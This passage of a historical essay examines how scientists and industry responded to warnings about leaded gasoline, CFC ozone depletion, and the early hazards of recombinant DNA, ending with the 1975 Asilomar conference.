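This was boundary work, since Kehoe used Patterson's training as a reason to distrust his conclusions about health. The complaint had some merit, because a geochemist's measurements could not by themselves establish a diagnosis. But the claim about natural lead depended on measuring tiny amounts of it, and Patterson was the expert in that. Kehoe did not suppress the article. He acknowledged that it raised an important question about whether people could adapt to the changes they had made to the Earth, though he thought they could adapt in the case of lead.

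Others pressured Patterson more directly. According to Needleman, a group from Ethyl visited Patterson and offered research support, which he saw as an attempt to "buy me out". He responded with a lecture predicting that scientists would show that Ethyl was poisoning people. Afterwards the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew his contracts, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him fired. Needleman's source for the trustees' actions is a 1992 letter from Patterson, who was recalling events from 27 years earlier. The order of events suggests retaliation, but does not prove why each funder withdrew.

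Kehoe and Patterson testified at Senator Muskie's hearings in June 1966. The Surgeon General had just told the subcommittee that low doses might cause subtle but serious harm, especially to children and pregnant women. Kehoe's evidence was that in thirty years of observing factory workers, he had seen no poisoning where employers kept exposure low. He admitted that this was not absolute proof.

Kehoe's most revealing answers concerned substitutes for lead. In the Senate Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution's transcript, *Air Pollution Abatement* (1966), Muskie asked him to assume that somebody had found a completely nontoxic additive that worked as well as lead, and asked whether switching to it would be desirable. Kehoe repeatedly declined to make the assumption. He said that, as a matter of principle, "we must investigate every material that we introduce into our environment", because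 there might be unknown effects. When pressed further, he finally said that he would gladly trade any risk for the certainty of safety.

In 1925 Kehoe wanted proof of harm before anyone stopped using lead, but in 1966 he wanted proof of safety before anyone replaced it. Under his later principle, manufacturers would have had to test leaded gasoline before putting it on sale in 1923. He did have one legitimate reason to treat the two differently, since he had four decades of experience with lead and none with a new additive. Still, he seems to have been favoring the product he knew more than applying a consistently strict standard of evidence.

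Patterson testified about a week later. He estimated that natural processes moved 10,000 tons of lead through the environment each year, while industry emitted millions. When Muskie asked whether it was logical to distinguish natural levels from typical ones, Patterson answered, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." He also said that public health agencies violated their duties when they worked with the industry to decide whether its product was dangerous.

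### The National Academy's panel

In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Academy of Sciences, through its research council, for what should have been an independent assessment of airborne lead. According to Needleman, nobody on the committee had worked on the subject. The Academy passed over Patterson and three other experienced researchers who were worried about lead, although it later made one of them, T. J. Chow, a consultant. Kehoe and employees of DuPont and Ethyl were also consultants. One DuPont scientist, who had long maintained that tetraethyl lead was harmless, wrote the sections on the additive and on disease in adults.

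Harriet Hardy, an expert on toxic metals, complained of bias. An Academy official replied that members served as individuals and that the Academy chose them for their competence, wherever they worked. That principle is defensible, but it does not explain why the Academy left out Patterson. The committee concluded in 1972 that there was no conclusive evidence of harm from low doses, and the industry publicised this as a clean bill of health.

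The EPA did not rely on the report. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, explain that people at the agency doubted the report's independence because of the panel's industry connections. The agency did not rely on Patterson's studies either. Its staff thought he was probably right, but they could not derive a limit on lead in gasoline from his findings, and they feared that the industry would attack him in court.

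For its second report on lead, in 1980, the Academy did put Patterson on the committee. He disagreed with most of the other members and wrote a dissenting chapter, in which he drew three human outlines with dots representing the lead in each body. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago* describes a single dot for a prehistoric person, while the outlines of a typical American and a patient with lead poisoning were so full of dots that they looked almost the same.

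### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Herbert Needleman's best-known study, published in 1979, gave much more direct evidence of harm. Blood tests mainly show recent exposure, so a child who had absorbed a lot of lead as a toddler might have an ordinary result by school age. Needleman and his colleagues instead collected teeth, which preserve a record of past exposure, from about 2,500 primary school children. They compared the lead in the teeth with how the children were doing at school. After allowing for family circumstances and other factors, they found that children with more lead did worse on every measure of school performance.

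The children had no obvious lead poisoning, so the result contradicted the claim that lead was harmless below Kehoe's threshold. But the researchers had not assigned lead to children at random, and poorer children may have both more lead in their bodies and more disadvantages at school. The statistical adjustment could remove only the differences the researchers had measured. Kovarik reports that scientists around the world repeated the work, which makes it less likely that the result was due to a peculiarity of the original sample.

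In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data. An EPA science advisory council eventually dismissed the charge, and the agency endorsed the study as pioneering work. In 1991 a second misconduct complaint led to an inquiry through the National Institutes of Health. Kovarik traces the idea for it to a law firm representing Ethyl, and writes that the outcome vindicated Needleman's methods and conclusions.

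Needleman is a party to the dispute as well as one of its main historians. He openly admired Patterson, and in his article he presents Kehoe as Patterson's opposite. He also shortened Kehoe's testimony when he quoted it, which is a reason to check his account against the transcript where possible.

### Why lead left gasoline

The phase-out began several years before the tooth study. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut three pollutants other than lead by 90%. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, favoured the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust as it passes over platinum. Lead ruins the platinum, so new cars needed unleaded fuel whatever anyone thought about lead and health, and leaded gasoline would have declined as people replaced their old cars.

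The EPA also wanted to reduce the lead in fuel for existing cars, and for this it had to argue from health. It gave the task to Kenneth Bridbord, a young physician, and David Hanson, who was just out of graduate school. The agency's first proposal, in February 1972, relied on an equation relating lead in the air to lead in the blood. Independent scientists correctly objected that the underlying data did not separate airborne lead from other sources. The agency accepted this and strengthened the regulation by changing its argument to emphasise children swallowing dust and dirt contaminated by exhaust.

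In December 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the average lead content of gasoline from about 2 grams per gallon to 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges overturned the regulation. In March 1976 the full appeals court restored it, holding that the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. The court thereby rejected the principle Kehoe had set out in 1925. The limit fell to 0.1 grams in 1986, and Congress's ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

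The average blood lead level of American children fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s. Bridbord and Hanson report that the proportion of young children above 10 micrograms fell by 98% between the late 1970s and around 2000. Less lead in food and paint contributed, but blood levels fell in step with the use of leaded gasoline. Bridbord and Hanson also note that before the phase-out, nearly every American child had more than 10 micrograms. Researchers could not study the effects of smaller amounts because they had almost no children with less lead for comparison. Kehoe's mistake in Dayton and Mexico had come from the same lack of unexposed people.

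### What identity adds to money

Money explains much of the companies' behaviour. In 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available that could stop knock. Kovarik found that General Motors had studied several others, and that Midgley had privately called alcohol "the fuel of the future". The difference between his public and private statements fits a commercial motive better than mere attachment to his invention, which might have led him to believe that it had no rivals.

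Two other scientists were more candid in private. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive for Ethyl, told a government official that he was "convinced that there is some hazard" and asked him to keep this confidential. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio public health official who also consulted for Ethyl, agreed with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body, but added, "I am afraid human progress cannot go on under such restrictions." Rosner and Markowitz found both letters in government archives. Hayhurst had no public to reassure in a private letter, so he probably believed what he said about progress, although Ethyl was also paying him. That belief was common in the 1920s, and not only in his profession.

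Identity is a more plausible influence on Kehoe. His private letter about Patterson was as confident as his public testimony, with none of Flinn's doubts. He had also started his career with a real achievement, investigating the factory deaths and finding ways to prevent more. If leaded gasoline was harming the public, he had spent the rest of his career reassuring people about a poison. He was still defending leaded gasoline as a professor emeritus, in *Salient Facts About Atmospheric Lead and Air Pollution*. Howard counts him among scientists who were often well-meaning and simply thought they knew best.

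But Kehoe may also have been sincerely mistaken, for reasons unrelated to protecting his self-respect. He had trained himself to look for illness in factory workers, and by that standard the public looked safe. His contaminated measurements would also have misled a scientist with no stake in the outcome. But if he had simply lacked knowledge, Patterson's cleaner measurements should have made him less certain that typical lead levels were natural. Instead, he defended his old results in 1965 and 1966. That is some evidence of motivated reasoning, but we can't tell from it how much was due to pride and how much to four decades of industry support.

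Hamilton and Henderson are a useful comparison because they were also experts on poisons and exhaust gases. Henderson had turned down an offer from General Motors to study tetraethyl lead because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow. Their professional identity came from protecting people against industrial hazards, so if it affected their judgment at all, it would have made them more willing to believe the warning. An expert's attachment to a profession can therefore make them more or less willing to believe a warning, depending on what they think the profession is for.

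Many of the people who opposed the EPA's regulation in the early 1970s had no apparent stake in leaded gasoline. Bridbord and Hanson recall resistance from public health scientists who were trying to protect children from lead paint and feared that gasoline would draw attention and money away from that work. Officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare also objected, which the two men attributed partly to resentment at sharing authority with a new agency. Professional pride may explain some of this opposition, but the evidence of harm at low doses was still weak, and paint was causing the worst poisonings. After more research on dust and children's blood, a committee from the same department recommended phasing out lead in gasoline.

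## Who rejected the warning about the ozone layer, and what settled the matter?

The manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) rejected the warning that their chemicals would destroy ozone, and many academic chemists kept their distance from F. Sherwood Rowland, the chemist who gave it. Atmospheric scientists mostly took the warning seriously from the start. Measurements settled the matter. Aircraft flights in 1987 showed that chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the Northern Hemisphere.

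### How CFCs reach the ozone layer and destroy it

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops.

Thomas Midgley, who had earlier led the research on leaded gasoline, developed CFCs at General Motors in 1928 as a safer replacement for refrigerants that were poisonous, flammable or explosive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*, a 1988 profile of Rowland, American companies were making 750 million pounds of CFCs a year by 1976, more than half for aerosol sprays.

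In the early 1970s the independent British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air from England to Antarctica, using a detector he had invented that could measure them at a few parts per trillion. In the American Meteorological Society's *Interview of F. Sherwood Rowland* (2007), Rowland recalls that Lovelock saw no possible harm in them and thought they might be useful for tracing air movements. Rowland, who worked at the University of California, Irvine, and had made his name studying radioactive atoms, wondered what eventually happened to the CFCs. Mario Molina, a young researcher who had just joined his laboratory, chose that question from several projects Rowland offered him.

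They spent about two months looking for anything near the ground that could destroy CFCs, and found nothing. Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara (2022), in *F. Sherwood Rowland*, explain why. Many gases break down in the lower atmosphere because they contain bonds between carbon and hydrogen, which other molecules attack, but the main CFCs have no such bonds. Ultraviolet light can split CFCs, but the oxygen and ozone overhead absorb the necessary wavelengths before they reach the lower atmosphere. CFCs therefore last for decades, and the air gradually carries them up to where that light is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

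Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which sunlight produces at that height. The two oxygen atoms join, releasing the chlorine atom to start again. Together, the reactions turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. Rowland and Molina calculated that a single chlorine atom might destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules before other reactions removed it.

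A laboratory in London had already measured how fast these reactions ran, so Rowland and Molina could do the calculation without new experiments. The loss they calculated was so large that they assumed they had made a mistake and spent three days redoing the work. *Nature* published their article in June 1974. That September, Rowland warned reporters that a tenth of the ozone layer could disappear within 50 years.

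### How the manufacturers responded

The industry began asking what happened to CFCs before Rowland and Molina did. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) quotes a 1972 invitation from DuPont, the largest manufacturer, to its competitors. DuPont wrote that nearly a billion pounds of these chemicals were escaping into the air each year and called it "prudent" to investigate any effects on plants and animals. Nineteen companies set up a programme that eventually spent at least $20 million on research in universities and government laboratories. The companies were not dismissing the risk by paying for this research, since it could have confirmed the warning.

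In public, the industry was much less open-minded. DuPont and the manufacturers' association called the hypothesis "purely speculative", and the manufacturers suggested that volcanoes or other natural forces were more likely to be the cause of any ozone loss. Other industry scientists and executives called the hypothesis nonsense. Company officials followed Rowland to his talks and asked hostile questions. In August 1977, the president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB was behind the criticism of CFCs.

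Nobody had measured any loss of ozone in 1974, so it was fair to call the hypothesis speculative, but calling it nonsense was dismissal. DuPont promised Congress that year that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health through their effect on ozone. Like Kehoe's offer on behalf of Ethyl in 1925, this promise placed the burden of proof on the critics.

Money explains the differences between companies well. In 1975 the household products company SC Johnson broke with the rest of the aerosol industry by selling sprays without CFCs and advertising against competitors who still used them. The substitutes were cheaper, and almost every American aerosol company had switched by the time the government banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978. Refrigeration and air-conditioning companies, which had no cheap replacement, disputed the science until the late 1980s.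 Pride is a weaker explanation, since aerosol and air-conditioning companies both mostly bought their CFCs from other companies.

### Which scientists took it seriously

Scientists were testing the hypothesis years before the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered, although the popular version of the story says that scientists as a whole rejected it until the hole proved them wrong. Two atmospheric scientists, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had described the same chlorine cycle at a conference in 1973, while studying exhaust from the planned Space Shuttle. Cicerone's group also confirmed Rowland and Molina's calculations. Andersen and colleagues count 67 citations of the *Nature* article in 1975 alone. Citations don't imply agreement, and Andersen and colleagues add that few scientists publicly supported the warning, but scientists were clearly not ignoring it.

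The National Academy of Sciences began forming a committee on the subject within months of publication, and its 1976 report supported the hypothesis. Rowland joked that the people crying wolf were now "a couple of crackpots and the National Academy of Science" (UC Irvine profile, 2000). The Academy elected him a member in 1978.

Rowland recalled that the closer scientists were to the subject, the more seriously they took the warning. Those in distant fields were more likely to object that CFCs are heavier than air and could never rise to the ozone layer. But winds mix the atmosphere too thoroughly for that to matter. When his group later collected air from an aircraft, the proportions of one common CFC at 2,000 and 30,000 feet matched to within half a percent. Lack of knowledge explains the objection better than professional identity does, because the people making it had no apparent attachment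 to CFCs.

Some meteorologists had doubts for a different reason. Rowland thought that chemists learn from experiments with a beginning, an end and a single cause. Meteorologists, in his view, look for cycles because they study an atmosphere where many things are always happening at once. A meteorologist might therefore suspect that any change in ozone was part of a natural cycle. This was reasonable, since ozone does vary with the seasons, the weather and the Sun.

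### Why chemists avoided Rowland

The evidence that chemists shunned Rowland is fairly strong, although much of it comes from Rowland himself. He said that from 1975 until about 1988, no American from outside his group applied to work with him as a postdoctoral researcher, and that chemistry departments did not invite him to speak. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues, two of whom worked with him at Irvine, also write that seminar invitations stopped for almost a decade.

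He was an outcast only in some respects. The federal government funded his research throughout, excellent postdoctoral researchers kept coming from the University of Tokyo, and he won several of the country's leading chemistry prizes. A graduate student, A. R. Ravishankara, wanted to study the atmosphere after going to hear him talk about radioactive atoms. Ravishankara later co-wrote the memoir with Finlayson-Pitts.

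Professional identity may explain some of the hostility. Darryl DesMarteau, a chemist at Clemson University, told the Los Angeles Times that Rowland had run into trouble because the chemicals he showed to be harmful were "the most marvelous" anyone could find. CFCs were stable, nontoxic and useful, so they reflected well on chemistry. Most professors earned nothing from selling them, but may still have disliked hearing that one of their field's best products was dangerous. This is a plausible reading of one chemist's remark, but nobody surveyed chemists to find out how many felt that way.

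Many people said they objected to Rowland's advocacy, not his chemistry. He had called for a ban almost immediately, and repeated the call to reporters, state legislatures and Congress. Cicerone said that academics distrusted colleagues who did this, and that anyone who went public as Rowland had "damn well better be right" or lose their reputation for good. Even in the department Rowland had founded, some chemists disliked the controversy, and others resented the intrusion of meteorology into their subject.

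Lovelock also thought Rowland was going too far. *Sherwood Rowland* (Brooks, 2012) reports that Lovelock asked for a "bit of British caution" in place of Rowland and Molina's "missionary" zeal. He had already said publicly that CFCs were harmless, which gave him a reason to resist the warning. But he may have asked for caution before a ban because he wanted more research, and his detector had made the discovery possible.

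Molina's experience helps to test this explanation. He shared the discovery with Rowland but was less outspoken. In the American Institute of Physics' *Neil Harris* (2009), an interview with one of Rowland's former students, both Harris and the historian questioning him believed that Molina had taken part in more official assessments than Rowland, which suggests that advocacy did matter.

Second, Rowland was still calling for a ban in 1988, when speaking invitations suddenly began to pour in again. If chemists had objected only to advocacy, they would presumably have kept avoiding him. As Cicerone's remark implies, they seem to have objected to advocacy before proof, and to have been readier to forgive it once the measurements supported him. Young American chemists may also have avoided him out of prudence, since many would later look for jobs in the chemical industry. Andersen and colleagues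 report that the industry tried to blacklist professors and students who used science to argue for regulation.

The industry made use of the complaint about advocacy. Kevin Fay, director of a lobby for CFC manufacturers and users, asked, "When you have been an advocate, does that color your scientific judgment?" In March 1988 a television programme planned a panel with Rowland, an environmentalist and someone from DuPont. The company's public affairs manager said he had suggested replacing one of the first two with "a true, objective scientist", Robert Watson. The programme dropped Rowland. Watson had just chaired the panel on ozone loss on which Rowland also served, so he was unlikely to describe the data differently. Rowland's chemistry was no longer seriously in dispute, and treating him as an advocate rather than an objective scientist was boundary work.

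### Why official estimates rose and fell

Doubts about the size of the danger had some basis in evidence. In 1976 the National Academy's best estimate was that about 7% of ozone (with a range from 2% to 20%) would eventually disappear if companies kept releasing CFCs at about the current rate. It raised the estimate to about 16% in 1979, then lowered it to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and between 2% and 4% in 1984.

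The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept improving their measurements of how fast the reactions ran. Haas notes that at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 reactions involving light take place in the stratosphere, and that most models included no more than about 150 of them (*Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, 1992). Forecasts also depended heavily on assumptions about future CFC use. Raising the assumed growth in emissions from 1.2% to 2.5% a year increased the predicted harm to public health by 90%.

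Rowland added to the confusion in 1976 by announcing that his earlier estimates had been 20% to 30% too high. His reason was that chlorine monoxide can combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which temporarily keeps the chlorine away from ozone. Brooks writes that Rowland had not checked the new result thoroughly or let other scientists review it, and that he found an error in it two months later. By then the Academy had postponed its report, and a British newspaper had suggested that the aerosol scare might be over.

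When the report appeared, the *New York Times* wrote that the Academy recommended a curb on aerosols, while the *Washington Post* wrote in its headline that the Academy opposed a ban. Brooks thinks the episode weakened the Academy's conclusions, whereas the Irvine profile calls the report a turning point in Rowland's favour. Both accounts can be true, since a committee can be confident about the chemistry and still hesitate over what to do.

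Anyone following the official figures in the early 1980s could reasonably have concluded that the danger was shrinking. Interest declined, and Rowland remembered those years as the low point. But the Academy never concluded that there would be no ozone loss, and the models could be wrong in either direction.

Waiting for proof was also riskier than it looked, because CFCs last for decades and those already in the air would keep destroying ozone long after production stopped. DuPont had promised to stop once there was evidence of harm, but stopping then could not have prevented most of that harm. Blood lead levels, by contrast, fell as the use of leaded gasoline declined.

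### The hole over Antarctica

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone from the ground since 1957. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported that much of the ozone above their station was disappearing every spring. Several research stations had recorded a loss of about 20% in 1981, but none had compared its results with the others'. Japanese scientists had published the first report of the loss in 1984 but didn't recognise its importance. Andersen and colleagues write that Farman went beyond his evidence when he blamed CFCs, because nobody had yet shown what was causing the loss.

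No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole, and scientists proposed several explanations. Some thought a change in the winds was lifting air with little ozone from lower altitudes. Others thought a peak in solar activity around 1980 had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, and her colleagues, including Rowland, argued that chlorine was responsible and that polar clouds were making it far more destructive than usual.

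Their explanation began with chlorine nitrate, the compound that had led Rowland to lower his estimates in 1976. Thin clouds form in the stratosphere in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. Chlorine nitrate reacts on the surface of the cloud particles and releases its chlorine in forms that sunlight can activate in spring. The cycle Rowland and Molina had described is slow there because the low sun produces few free oxygen atoms, but chlorine monoxide molecules can also release their chlorine by reacting with one another.

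Rowland's laboratory had come close to finding this earlier. Harris recalls that a postdoctoral researcher was trying to measure how fast chlorine nitrate reacts with water vapour, could not get consistent results, and assumed that he and Rowland had made a mistake. The reaction was very slow in the gas but fast on surfaces. Harris also thinks that few atmospheric chemists knew much about the polar clouds, which other specialists studied. Rowland and Molina therefore missed the most severe effect of CFCs for the same kind of reason that others had missed the danger altogether.

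In August and September 1987, NASA flew aircraft from southern Chile into the ozone hole to test the explanations for it. Rising air would have brought up more of the gases that are common near the ground, but the measurements indicated that the air had sunk. Nitrogen oxides should have been plentiful if they had caused the hole, but they were unusually scarce. Chlorine monoxide was hundreds of times more abundant than normal. As the aircraft crossed into the hole, chlorine monoxide rose steeply at almost the same places where ozone fell steeply.

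This was the decisive test because the explanations led to different predictions and the results matched only one. In October the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told Congress that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial gases containing chlorine were largely responsible. Rowland had mocked the idea that changes in weather and winds were to blame as "the tooth fairy theory". That was unfair to the meteorologists, because the hole does depend on the weather. Strong winds circle Antarctica in winter and isolate the air above it, which then gets cold enough for the clouds to form.

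### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont's promise

The Antarctic flights did not show whether ozone was declining over heavily populated areas. NASA and other American and United Nations agencies had set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986 to find out. For this independent assessment, more than 100 scientists reanalysed nearly all the satellite and ground-station data instead of only reviewing published articles.

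Harris, then a graduate student, did much of the analysis of the ground measurements. Previous researchers had averaged the whole year and given less weight to the winter months, when ozone varies more. When he analyzed each month separately, he found a winter decline they had missed. He thinks they could have found it sooner if they had looked at the data by season.

The satellite data erred in the opposite direction, appearing to show ozone falling worldwide by about 1% a year. Harris recalls that the NASA scientists trusted their instruments until, at the first meeting, a specialist from another agency explained how carefully he had calibrated the ground network since the early 1960s. NASA checked and found that it had misjudged how quickly a part of the satellite instruments was wearing out. The panel's own smaller figures were easier to trust because it had rejected the alarming satellite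 result.

In March 1988 the panel reported that the annual average amount of ozone across the middle and higher latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986. The winter loss was 2.3% to 6.2%, whereas most models had predicted only 0.8% to 2.0%. These figures allowed for the solar cycle and other natural changes. The panel concluded that CFCs and other gases might account for all or only part of the northern loss. It was more confident about Antarctica, where more than half the ozone was disappearing in spring, and judged that man-made chlorine was the main cause.

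Rowland led the panel's work on these trends, so critics could have objected that an advocate was judging his own case. But Mack McFarland, DuPont's chief science adviser on CFCs, also took part. Harris remembers him as one of the best at asking questions that moved the discussion forward. Nobody at DuPont could easily say that outsiders had overlooked something, because the company's own expert had examined the evidence with them.

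Later that month DuPont promised for the first time to phase out CFC production, which the Los Angeles Times described as a reaction to the panel's findings. The company was honoring the commitment it had made 14 years earlier, in 1974. Kehoe, in contrast, went on defending his old results when Patterson produced better measurements. One difference is that the lead industry had paid for nearly all lead research, while public agencies paid for much of the ozone research, so DuPont could not control what scientists measured.

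### Did measurements or substitutes change the industry's mind?

DuPont's decision may also have depended on whether it had something else to sell. In 1987 a team of experts working for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) identified replacements for CFCs and estimated that they would cost three to five times as much to produce. A manufacturer could profit from the replacements only if regulation stopped its competitors from selling CFCs. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty aimed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century, which gave companies a reason to expect a market for replacements.

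Governments agreed on the treaty before scientists had announced the aircraft results and six months before the Trends Panel reported. They therefore acted without the proof of harm that the industry had asked for, although they already knew about the ozone hole. DuPont did not promise to end production until March 1988, even though the replacements and the treaty both existed in the autumn of 1987. The measurements therefore seem to explain the timing of its decision better than either of those does, though the prospect of selling replacements probably made the decision much easier.

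American aerosol companies switched to substitutes for CFCs several years before anyone reported a measured loss of ozone, so a substitute can be enough to make companies change without a measurement. It was not enough in Europe, where aerosol companies faced little pressure from customers or regulators. They kept claiming that no alternatives were available, even though European sprays sold in the United States contained no CFCs. Evidence also persuaded some companies more slowly than others, and the British manufacturer Imperial Chemical Industries was still slow to accept the science after the Montreal Protocol.

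Haas, who interviewed more than 35 people, argues that an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries, persuaded governments and manufacturers to act. In his view, its most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, because their decisions changed the situation for everyone else. His account helps explain why the United States moved before most of Europe. It explains the timing less well, because many of the same scientists had been giving the same warning since 1974 and had achieved little, except on aerosols, until ozone losses were measured.

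Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more credit to formal assessments, which turned scattered and disputed research into conclusions that negotiators could not easily set aside. Parson also stresses the technical panels that advised governments after the Montreal Protocol. Engineers from companies that used CFCs sat on these panels and worked out how to replace the chemicals, often faster and more cheaply than the industry had predicted. This suggests that measurements and substitutes are not entirely separate explanations, because the measurements led to stricter rules, which gave companies a reason to look for substitutes. Serving on the panels also gave the engineers an honourable part in solving the problem, which should reduce resistance if the identity explanation is right, but by then many of their employers were legally required to change.

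Governments strengthened the treaty repeatedly from 1990 onward. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the 2022 international assessment projected ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and 2040 over most of the world. NOAA (2026) says this recovery is still on track, even though unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years.

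## Why did molecular biologists raise an alarm over recombinant DNA and then withdraw it?

Molecular biologists raised the alarm over recombinant DNA because they had learned to combine genes in new ways and did not know whether any of the results could cause disease. Unlike Rowland, who had warned about a product that other people sold, they were asking one another, and themselves, to stop. They withdrew the alarm between 1976 and 1979, after specialists in infectious disease concluded that the bacterium used in most of the experiments was very unlikely to start an epidemic. By then the biologists also badly wanted that conclusion, because legislators were threatening to regulate their work and companies were starting to invest in it.

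### What the biologists feared

Scientists make recombinant DNA by splicing together genes from different organisms, using enzymes that cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. In 1972 researchers in California found that one of these enzymes, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it has cut can join. Scientists can use it to insert a toad gene, for example, into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass to one another. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the toad gene as it multiplies. This process, called gene cloning, produces enough of a single gene to study.

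Biologists usually put recombinant DNA into *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. They feared that a bacterium with a new gene might infect a laboratory worker and spread to other people. Depending on the gene, it might resist antibiotics, make a toxin or carry DNA from a tumour virus. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, lists stranger worries, such as *E. coli* that could break down cellulose, the main material in plant fibre. The harm from lead or CFCs depends on how much people release, but bacteria multiply, so one accident might be enough to cause harm. Biologists therefore had good reason to think about the danger before anyone had measured it.

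### Pollack's telephone call

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, hoped to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. After she described the plan that June on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack reminded Berg that SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and that *E. coli* "grows in your gut".

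Pollack's worry was plausible. Researchers had discovered around 1960 that SV40 had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. By 1973 there was no sign of extra cancer among the several million people who had received it, but nobody had searched thoroughly.

Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg saw no real danger at first and expected the experiment to help explain cancer. He then consulted other scientists, some of whom told him there was a line nobody should cross until they knew more. That autumn he postponed the experiment. He had no new measurement of the hazard, so he seems to have changed his mind because of what colleagues thought.

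Berg gave up relatively little by stopping. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Berg continued the part that interested him most, using SV40 to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells, and that this work contributed to his 1980 Nobel Prize.

Mertz had more to lose, and she told Berg that she would not pursue her original project. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she had taken a course from the biologist Ethan Signer, who warned that genetic manipulation could make poor and marginalised people easier to exploit. She recalled in 1977 that she had more or less held "the radical point of view" that scientists shouldn't develop genetic engineering at all. Her doubts seem to have come more from the politics of the 1960s than from her profession.

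In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in humans. One exchange shows how belief in a profession's purpose can make its risks look acceptable. Francis Black of Yale argued that if scientists believed in their mission of controlling cancer, five or ten deaths "might be a small price" for the lives they could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily, because the victims might have no connection with the research.

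### The moratorium

That June, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used EcoRI to join two plasmids. Two researchers asked the organisers for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

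Berg met six colleagues, including Watson, in April 1974. In July they published a letter, which Cohen and Boyer also signed. The letter asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international conference. Grace reports that everybody observed this moratorium.

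Some of the biologists who raised the alarm had the most to gain from the technique, in both prizes and money. Their sense of what a responsible scientist does seems to have outweighed those motives, at least for a few months.

*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zürich molecular biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop" by collecting the first interesting results and then asking everybody else to stop. The complaint was probably unfair, because the moratorium stopped the Americans' own experiments too. But in November 1974, while it was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique.

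Niels Jerne, an immunologist who chaired the council of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), reacted more as a simple identity explanation would predict. In August 1974 he said that his laboratory's plan to put human antibody genes into a bacterium was "entirely harmless". He dismissed the risk before his laboratory had done the experiment. He agreed to help Berg organise the conference, then took no part in it. He told Berg that he had been ill, but EMBO's executive secretary, John Tooze, recalled that Jerne objected to the whole idea because he thought regulations should not restrict a scientist's curiosity.

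### Who went to Asilomar and what they left out

About 150 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975, to decide whether to resume the experiments and under what precautions. Berg made the final choice of whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

They assumed they were the right people to decide. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, calls belief in science's right to regulate itself the central theme of the controversy. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own and that the public should take part. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist on the organising committee, claimed that most people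 "just read and threw away" the letter. Nobody from the group attended, partly by its own choice. One member, Jonathan King of MIT, thought that sending a single left-wing critic to face 150 scientists would have been a set-up.

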